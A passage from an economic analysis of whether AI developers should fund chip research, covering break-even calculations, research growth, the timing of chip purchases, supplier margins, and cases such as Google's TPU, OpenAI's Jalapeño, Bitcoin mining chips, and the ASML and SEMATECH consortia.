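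With λ at 0.5, the $500 billion in Davidson's trillion-dollar footnote is enough for a doubling only if the buyer spreads it over about four years or more. With λ at 2/3, it is enough in theory even if spent in a single year, but few research organizations could use several times their normal budget well that quickly.

The calculation is heavily simplified. It keeps the industry's own spending flat at $75 billion, treats all chip research as one activity, and counts results as soon as the buyer has paid for them. It also measures the 6.9% increase against today's stock, although the industry keeps adding to that stock. If chips must be twice as good as they would otherwise have been at the end of the period, the three costs with λ at 0.5 rise to about $910 billion, $600 billion and $565 billion, and spreading the work over ten years instead of three saves very little.

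A doubling also costs more today. With research spending at $150 billion a year, a stock of $2.2 trillion and λ at 0.5, the original method puts the cost at about $1.2 trillion for a doubling in one year, $810 billion in three years and $670 billion in ten. A buyer with $1 trillion for chips and research together would not benefit from paying any of these amounts, but might benefit from paying for a smaller improvement.

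### How quickly research spending can grow

A one-year crash programme is unlikely anyway. Davidson based the forecast of 17% yearly growth after "wake up" on how fast other research had grown when demand for it was high:

| Research | Period | Growth per year, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| All US federal research, including the Second World War | 1937–1953 | 11% |
| US defence research | 1950–1962 | 15% |
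| US civilian research | 1950–1966 | 17% |
| US space research | 1954–1966 | 36% |
| ASML | 2016–2021 | 17% |
| Nvidia | 2016–2021 | 19% |

None of these is a close match. Space research grew fastest but started small, and Davidson considered the wartime figure unreliable. Nvidia and ASML could hire people from other chip companies, but the industry as a whole would have to attract newcomers. Davidson thought enough skilled people could move over from finance, physics and other areas of materials science. Growth below 8% or above 35% would have surprised him.

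Even at 17%, progress speeds up slowly, because the research stock takes years to catch up. After ten years of 17% growth, yearly research is about 5.5 times its starting level, while the stock is only 2.4 times as large. The table uses continuous growth rates and ignores crowding:

| Years after research speeds up | Growth of research stock | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
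| 0 | 5.4% | 28% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 8.9% | 46% | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 12.2% | 63% | 1.1 years |
| 15 | 14.6% | 76% | 11 months |
| Eventually | 17% | 88% | 9 months |

This is why the *Takeoff speeds report* warns of a lag of more than ten years before FLOP per dollar grows at the new pace. Some of the benefit comes earlier, but after three years chips are only about 17% better than they would have been on the old trend, and one extra doubling takes a little over six years. Crowding lengthens the lag, while a sudden jump in spending would shorten it.

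The surge may already have started. If the industry's research spending rose from $80 billion in 2022 to nearly $150 billion in 2026, it grew about 17% a year, or 13% after inflation. Some of the increase went to higher pay and to computation for the chip companies' own use, so research itself probably grew more slowly. Still, 13% is closer to the growth Davidson expected after a surge in demand than to the 5% expected without one.

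### Waiting for better chips

A buyer can also get better chips by waiting while other companies pay for the research. FLOP per dollar already doubles about every 1.7 to 2.5 years, so paying for one extra doubling gets the buyer better chips about two years early. With λ at 0.5 and Davidson's original figures, that doubling costs about half a trillion dollars.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a developer should wait if it has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. The later it buys its chips, the faster they are, but the less time it has to use them:

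computation by the deadline = speed per dollar on the day of purchase × time left

If speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a short delay in buying chips raises the speed each dollar buys by a fraction equal to g times the delay. It also cuts the time left to use the chips by a fraction equal to the delay divided by the time left. These effects balance when the time left is 1 ÷ g, which is about 3.6 years at 28% a year and 2.5 years at the 40% rate of recent years. A developer should wait until that much time remains before its deadline, or buy immediately if less remains.

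Waiting to buy chips often gains a developer little. Suppose the deadline is five years away and g is 28%. A developer that buys now has five years of use at today's speed. If it waits 1.4 years, it gets 3.6 years of use from chips that are 1.5 times as fast, so it does only 7% more computation.

Sevilla and colleagues also accounted for improvements in software, which give a developer another reason to start a training run later. In an updated version, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times, and finds that a run longer than about 8.6 months isn't worthwhile. Training runs have been getting about 40% longer each year and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027. But better software is less of a reason to delay buying chips, because a developer can run new software on chips it already has.

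Developers don't seem to have planned their training runs this way. In a set of 95 runs up to about 2023, the longest lasted six months, and the average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier, so developers got only about half of the FLOP per dollar then available. If developers were trading time for better hardware, shorter runs should have used better chips than longer ones in the same year, but there was almost no sign of this.

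The formula leaves out two facts that help explain the mismatch. New chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that postpones a run by a few weeks rarely gets better hardware. The developer also keeps its chips after the run and can use them for something else.

Developers with fast-growing budgets now get much of the benefit of waiting for better chips without having to wait. A developer that triples its computation every year buys most of its chips later anyway, and can choose the best ones available each time, so it has little reason to leave today's money unspent. But it also has less reason to pay for chip research itself, because other companies will pay to improve those later chips.

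### Can AI supply the missing engineers?

AI systems already do some chip design work. In 2022, Dally described a program that adapts Nvidia's standard cells, the small building blocks of its chips, to a new manufacturing process. The job had taken about ten people most of a year, and the program could do most of it in a few days on a couple of GPUs. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and that Google had included the change in an upcoming TPU.

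OpenAI used its own models while designing a custom chip with Broadcom. Greg Brockman said in October 2025 that the models had found ways to make parts of the chip considerably smaller. OpenAI's engineers usually recognized the ideas as ones they would have reached themselves, perhaps a month later. This is useful evidence about the shortage of engineers, because it suggests that AI was getting through a backlog they didn't have time for. But it comes from a company that sells AI, and none of these examples includes a measurement of how much sooner a whole chip was ready. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the examples probably understate what AI can do now.

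Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes directly from experienced engineers to new ones at companies that don't develop AI, so AI developers have little of it to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and an AI system often can't test an idea without a physical experiment.

The other limits on research would also reduce the gain from more design labour. Suppose AI made design labour ten times as plentiful while the number of laboratories and test chips stayed the same. If labour accounts for 60% of research input, as in the earlier example, total input would rise by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4. With λ at 0.5, that would only double a year's progress.

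Speeding up AI engineers could help more than adding more of them, because it would shorten tasks that must be done in order without adding duplicated work. They would still have to wait for factories to make test chips, so the biggest time savings should come in designing chips for existing processes, where factories can start printing within weeks. Faster design work would shorten the development of a new process or lithography machine much less, because those need a lot of physical testing.

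## Who pays for the research and who keeps the gain

The calculations so far assume that the buyer keeps the whole benefit of the research it pays for. In practice, rivals buy the better chips too, suppliers raise their prices, and knowledge spreads.

### Where the gain goes

If OpenAI paid Nvidia to develop a better chip, Nvidia would want to sell it to everyone. OpenAI would get more computation for its money but no lead over Anthropic or Google.

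Suppliers take part of the gain through the prices they charge. When developers want more chips than factories can make, a chip's price depends on what its computation is worth to the highest bidders, so a chip that does twice the work might sell for nearly twice as much. According to Epoch AI, memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, so much of the gain from a better processor might go to memory makers instead of the company that did the research.

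Knowledge leaks more slowly, as engineers change employers and competitors take finished chips apart. A contractor such as Broadcom, which helps both Google and OpenAI build chips, can also use experience from one client in its work for the next.

Buyers as a group have still kept most of the past gains. From the P100 to the GB300, performance per chip doubled about 7.6 times, according to Epoch AI's figures. Higher prices offset 2.5 of those doublings, and buyers kept 5.2, a little over two thirds. The growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips give almost the same share, 71%. Some of the price increase paid for more silicon and memory in each chip, so it wasn't all profit for suppliers.

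### Break-even for a buyer that keeps only a share

Suppose research multiplies FLOP per dollar by k, but the buyer keeps only a share s of the doublings because prices rise. Its own FLOP per dollar then rises by a factor of k^s, and the break-even rule becomes:

R < B × (1 − 1/k^s)

As an example, take eight equal developers that together spend $1.2 trillion on chips over three years, or $150 billion each. Another $100 billion of research would raise today's research stock of $2.2 trillion by 4.5%. With r at 5.2, and ignoring crowding and delays, that makes chips 26% better. The table shows the most that the improvement is worth to one developer and to all eight:

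| Share of the gain that buyers keep | Worth to one developer | Worth to all eight |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $31 billion | $248 billion |
| 70%, as in the past | $22 billion | $179 billion |
| Half | $16 billion | $131 billion |
| A quarter | $8 billion | $67 billion |

The eight developers should share the $100 billion cost of the research unless suppliers would take most of the gain. No developer should pay for it alone, even if suppliers would take none of the gain. A developer that did would have $50 billion left for chips, which would buy as much computation as $63 billion buys today. Each of its rivals would get three times as much, or what $189 billion buys today.

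The share of the gain that buyers keep also changes how large a budget must be before any research pays off. Keeping a share s of the doublings has the same effect as multiplying r by s, so the threshold becomes S ÷ (s × r). With today's stock and r at 5.2, the threshold is about $420 billion if buyers keep the whole gain, $600 billion if they keep 70%, and $850 billion if they keep half.

### How GATE represents research that benefits others

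Epoch AI calls *GATE*'s optional setting for this problem the R&D wedge and writes it as ξ. The planner makes its plans as if only 1/ξ of its research money counted:

expected growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (I ÷ ξ)^λ

Here H is hardware efficiency, I is yearly research spending and λ is the crowding exponent, as before. The default ξ is 8, with a range of 2 to 20. The same wedge applies to software research. The planner never updates its expectations, and carries out its original plan even when research turns out better than it expected.

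An eightfold discount sounds drastic, but it does little at *GATE*'s default λ of 0.14. Dividing spending by 8 divides expected growth by 8^0.14, or about 1.34, so the planner still expects three quarters of the true progress. If better chips were worth the same to it as before, it would cut its research by only about 29%. With λ at 0.5, the same wedge would make it cut research by seven eighths. (The formula that *GATE* prints for the return on an extra dollar leaves out a division by ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look about six times more attractive, the opposite of what Epoch AI intended.)

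The default of 8 for the wedge, ξ, is hard to check. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that American companies' research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies themselves. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, which would put ξ nearer 50. Both estimates concern companies that sell the results of their research, and a chip buyer is in a different position. *GATE* also has no prices or competing companies, so it can't represent a supplier raising its price when chips improve, and the wedge only lowers the return the planner expects from research in general.

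### What buyers already pay through chip prices

Nvidia spends about 6 cents of each dollar of sales on research, much less than it keeps as profit. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so making the products took about 25 cents of each dollar. Operating expenses, including research, took another 8 cents, which left 67 cents as operating profit.

Buying more chips doesn't increase spending on chip research by much. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion in a year, while its operating expenses rose by $3.4 billion. Even if the entire increase in expenses had gone to research, it would be less than 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

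Nvidia has enough money for research and profits from selling better chips, so it presumably already funds the projects it thinks will earn the most. A developer that offers to pay for research at Nvidia may therefore pay for work Nvidia would have done anyway. The money makes a difference only for projects that are worth more to the developer than to Nvidia, such as a circuit that suits one company's models.

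### A margin can be avoided only once

A developer can also try to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's price is four times the cost of production. If the developer designs its own chip and its contractor takes a 50% margin, the price falls to twice the cost, and FLOP per dollar doubles even if the new chip is technically no better.

Eliminating the entire margin would give the buyer two doublings, but this saving can't be repeated. At the pace of 2023 to 2025, ordinary improvement gives two doublings in about three and a half years and can then continue. Servers are only about 60% of a data center's total cost, so halving their price gives the buyer just 43% more computation per dollar.

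The two kinds of gain are easy to confuse. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 per dollar and Nvidia's GB300 only 2.33, but the TPU is priced near cost and the GB300 at market. If Nvidia sold the GB300 at cost, and its margin on that chip matched the company average, the GB300's score would rise to about 9.2, well ahead of the TPU's.

Part of the GB300's score comes from its unusually high 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, it scores roughly 1.4 at the market price and 5.6 at cost, and the at-cost score is about the same as the TPU's. Avoiding Nvidia's margin could therefore account for all of Google's advantage. This calculation is rough because Google's costs include its own contractor's margin and peak speeds don't show how well either chip runs real models.

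Google still gains from the saving. By Epoch AI's figures, it spent about $9 billion on v6e chips in 2025, and the same peak performance in GB300s would have cost about $23 billion. Saving $14 billion in a year can pay for a lot of chip engineers. But most of that $14 billion is a transfer from Nvidia's shareholders to Google's, rather than a gain for the world as a whole.

Margins can also shrink without custom chips. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. If that drop came entirely from lower prices, buyers would get about 13% more for their money, but they would gain nothing if it came from more expensive memory or other parts.

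### Google and Amazon

Google's first TPU is probably the clearest case of a buyer paying for chip research because of its computing bill. In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers for speech recognition alone. It rushed to develop a chip that would only run models, and bought GPUs for training. It wanted the chip to deliver ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU.

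Google designed the chip, built it and had it working in data centers within 15 months. The chip used a 28-nanometre process that factories had already been running for years, which saved time and money. Google never published the cost. Khazraee and colleagues' data put a set of masks for that process at $2.25 million. Engineers' pay would have been much more, so a total in the tens of millions of dollars is plausible.

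In a 2017 paper, Google's engineers reported that the TPU ran models 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its time. They couldn't publish prices, so they used performance per watt as a stand-in for cost. A server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with GPUs. Google would have recovered what it spent on the chip even if its computing bill for voice recognition had been modest. Much of the gain came from circuits built for neural networks, which GPUs then lacked. Nvidia began adding such circuits in 2017, so a developer that starts designing a chip now can't expect a similar jump.

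Google kept its TPUs to itself for some years, then began renting them to cloud customers, who now include its direct rival Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs outright. Google evidently thinks it can earn more from its research by renting and selling the chips to rivals than by withholding them.

Amazon took longer. In 2015 it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, for a reported $350 million. Amazon's first chip for running AI models reached customers in 2019, and its first training chip, Trainium, became generally available in 2022. Trainium2 followed in December 2024. The $350 million is a poor measure of what Trainium cost, because the same team also designed Amazon's server processors and network chips, and Amazon hasn't published its later spending.

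Trainium2 shows how little of the gain may reach the final user. According to Epoch AI's data, the chip delivers more than four times the H100's performance per dollar at Amazon's cost. When Amazon launched it, the company told cloud customers to expect 30 to 40% better performance per dollar than from its GPU servers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one uses a chip's peak speed and the other the rental price of a server doing real work. But Amazon only has to charge a little less than the price of renting Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't have to pass on the rest of its savings.

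### OpenAI's chip

OpenAI is the first company that mainly develops AI models to get a competitive chip of its own working. It announced the chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI wanted more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplies the network technology, and Celestica builds the boards and racks.

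How long OpenAI's chip took to develop depends on which steps are counted. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to build up during 2027, with most of the output towards the end of that year. On that schedule, getting from the first hire to large-volume production would take more than three years, which is still fast for a new team.

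In early tests, Jalapeño generated more text per megawatt than Nvidia's new Rubin chips and about the same amount per dollar of total cost, according to Shan and colleagues. The Rubin results relied on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, while Jalapeño ran without it. Shan and colleagues estimate that this method gives a three- to fivefold saving, so Jalapeño could become considerably cheaper to use. But OpenAI supplied the figures, and the tests used older models and short, simple exchanges.

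It is harder to tell how much of this is a technical gain. Jalapeño and Rubin use the same TSMC process and dies of similar size. Jalapeño's die has about three quarters of Rubin's peak 4-bit speed but uses less power, so the two are close in peak operations per watt. Shan and colleagues credit part of the cost advantage to Broadcom's margin, which is lower than Nvidia's though still high, and the rest to a design that wastes less time and energy moving data. They cite Meta and Microsoft, whose chip projects started much earlier and have achieved less, as evidence that a lower margin alone doesn't make a chip competitive.

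Shan and colleagues write that data center power limits OpenAI more than money does. If a developer can get only a fixed amount of power, a chip that does 25% more work per watt gives it 25% more computation, whatever the chip costs. An improved version of Jalapeño, already in production in August, should do about 25% more work per watt than the first.

The chip is for running models, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* expresses doubt that its 4-bit format is accurate enough for training. Its peak speed with 8-bit numbers is only a quarter of its peak speed with 4-bit numbers. OpenAI will still have to buy other chips for training and for many of its experiments.

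OpenAI hasn't published what Jalapeño cost. In February 2025, industry sources told Reuters that one version of such a chip could cost $500 million, and perhaps twice that with software and supporting hardware. Whether $1 billion is a lot depends on the number of chips. Shan and colleagues put a pair of racks with 128 chips at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip:

| Deployment | Chips | Development cost per chip |
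|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts (OpenAI's next goal) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 gigawatt | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10 gigawatts (the full plan with Broadcom) | 8 million | $125 |

Development could cost OpenAI as much per chip as the hardware if it deploys only 100 megawatts, but would add little to the cost of each chip at 10 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Broadcom aim to finish the full deployment by the end of 2029, and they will need several generations of chips, each with its own development costs. Even so, $1 billion spent developing a chip that cuts costs by a tenth pays for itself after $10 billion of purchases.

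No other company of this kind is as far along. Anthropic's custom-chip team of 15 people is too small to design a chip like Jalapeño alone. For now, Anthropic gets many of the benefits of custom chips by renting Google's and Amazon's. Those companies have already paid for the development, but they can charge whatever the market allows.

### Bitcoin mining chips

Bitcoin mining is a purer example of research that everyone ends up sharing. Miners' computers guess the answer to a puzzle, and the first to succeed wins a fixed number of bitcoins. By 2012 most miners used GPUs. A small Chinese team called Avalon designed a chip that could only make these guesses, and paid for it largely by taking advance orders. The first batch was 300 machines at about $1,300 each, less than $400,000 in total. The chip used a roughly decade-old 110-nanometre process, and the first machines shipped in January 2013,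 within a few months of the orders.

A good GPU used about 500 joules for a billion guesses, Avalon's machine used about 9, and the leading chips of 2016 used about 0.1. Mining had become roughly 5,000 times as efficient in four years, which shows how much even small sums of money can achieve when nobody has yet designed a chip for the job.

Faster machines did not earn miners as a group any more bitcoins, because the Bitcoin network makes the puzzle harder as total computing power rises, so that someone wins about every ten minutes. The first owners of Avalon machines earned their money back very quickly. Once other miners had similar machines, the early owners lost their advantage, and anyone still mining with a GPU lost money.

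AI developers are only partly in this position. They can all gain from cheaper computation, because it lets them make better models and serve more users. But to the extent that a developer wants computation in order to beat its rivals, a chip that everyone can buy is worth as little to it as a faster mining machine was to miners as a group.

### Joint funding of machines and processes

A custom chip works well as a private investment because the buyer owns the design. No buyer can own a manufacturing process or a lithography machine in the same way, because one buyer's orders are too small to keep a factory or equipment maker in business. Companies have usually shared the cost of research on manufacturing processes and equipment.

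The best-known case is the 2012 agreement in which Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped ASML pay for its research:

| Company | Research funding | Stake in ASML | Price of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | 15% | €2.5 billion |
| TSMC | €276 million | 5% | €0.8 billion |
| Samsung | €276 million | 3% | €0.5 billion |

Of the more than €5 billion, €1.38 billion was research funding. The rest paid for shares, and ASML passed that money on to its existing shareholders, though news reports often present the whole sum as money for EUV. The research funding came to about €276 million a year over five years, when ASML was spending some €590 million a year of its own. Some of this funding, including most of Intel's research money, was for machines that could handle larger wafers. The industry shelved the larger wafers soon afterwards.

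The arrangement spread the risk and gave ASML a reason to keep going when EUV was years late. If ASML charged high prices for a machine its customers had helped to develop, they would get some of the money back as shareholders. ASML's share price more than tripled by the end of 2017, so those who kept their shares until then profited.

Intel provided 60% of the research money, but this did not keep the results from its rivals. ASML promised to sell its EUV machines to every chipmaker without restriction. TSMC and Samsung were the first to sell chips made with EUV, in 2019, while Intel's first such processors arrived at the end of 2023. Over those four years, Intel got the least from the technology of the three companies, mainly because its rivals learned to use it faster.

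SEMATECH, an American research consortium, began in 1987, when US chipmakers were losing market share to Japanese companies. Fourteen companies joined, and the US government matched their contributions with about $100 million a year. Members paid dues in proportion to their chip sales, up to a limit, so a large company couldn't easily leave the others to pay for the research. Members soon found that they didn't want to share their best manufacturing methods with each other, so SEMATECH shifted towards helping American equipment makers, whose machines all the members bought.

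American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, but it is unclear how much SEMATECH contributed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total. They were probably avoiding duplicated work, which is a real saving. But a buyer that wants a consortium to speed up progress runs the risk that members will use it to spend less. Three of the founding members had left by 1993, and government funding ended in 1996.

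Imec, a research center in Belgium, has lasted much longer. The Flemish government founded it in 1984 and still pays part of its budget, but most of its income comes from companies. Chipmakers, equipment makers and designers pay to join a program, send engineers and share the results. They do this years before a process goes into production, when the knowledge is still too general to give any of them much advantage. Imec received one of ASML's first two EUV prototypes in 2006, so companies could learn to use the technology without each buying a machine that wasn't ready for production.

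### What developers and governments could do

If an AI developer funds research alone, the sensible choice is a chip design for an existing manufacturing process. It costs about a billion dollars, takes a few years and applies to all the chips the developer orders. Part of the saving comes from paying a lower margin to suppliers, so the project can pay off even if the chip is only about as good as Nvidia's. The main risk is that the chip falls behind Nvidia's, because Nvidia can spread the cost of nearly $30 billion a year of research over far more sales.

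Research on memory, lithography or new processes makes more sense as a joint project. In the eight-developer example, each would pay $12.5 billion and gain $16 billion to $31 billion, depending on how much of the benefit suppliers keep. Each would do better if the other seven paid, so they would need something like SEMATECH's dues to stop members from withholding their share. American law has reduced the antitrust risk of such joint research since 1984, though regulators would still look closely at a deal among the largest buyers of AI chips.

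Developers that fund chip research can also ask for something in return that rivals don't get, such as shares in the chipmaker or early access to production. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each, if OpenAI used enough of AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. That deal rewarded purchases, but a developer could ask for similar terms when it pays for research. Early access may be worth more than shares while chips are scarce, because getting a better chip six months before rivals can matter.

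Governments can justify research that no company would pay for, because they can count the gains of every buyer in the country. If five of the eight developers were American, the $100 billion project would be worth about $155 billion to them, assuming that buyers kept the whole gain. If suppliers took half, it would be worth only $82 billion to the five. Whether the government should pay would then depend on where the suppliers were, since higher profits at Nvidia would stay largely in the United States while those at TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML would mostly go abroad.

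A government also has less reason than a company to avoid paying Nvidia's margin, since doing so mostly moves money between firms. Its money would do more good in early, shared research like imec's, where companies spend less because they can't keep the results to themselves. It would have to check that the companies involved didn't cut their own research budgets in response, as SEMATECH's members did.
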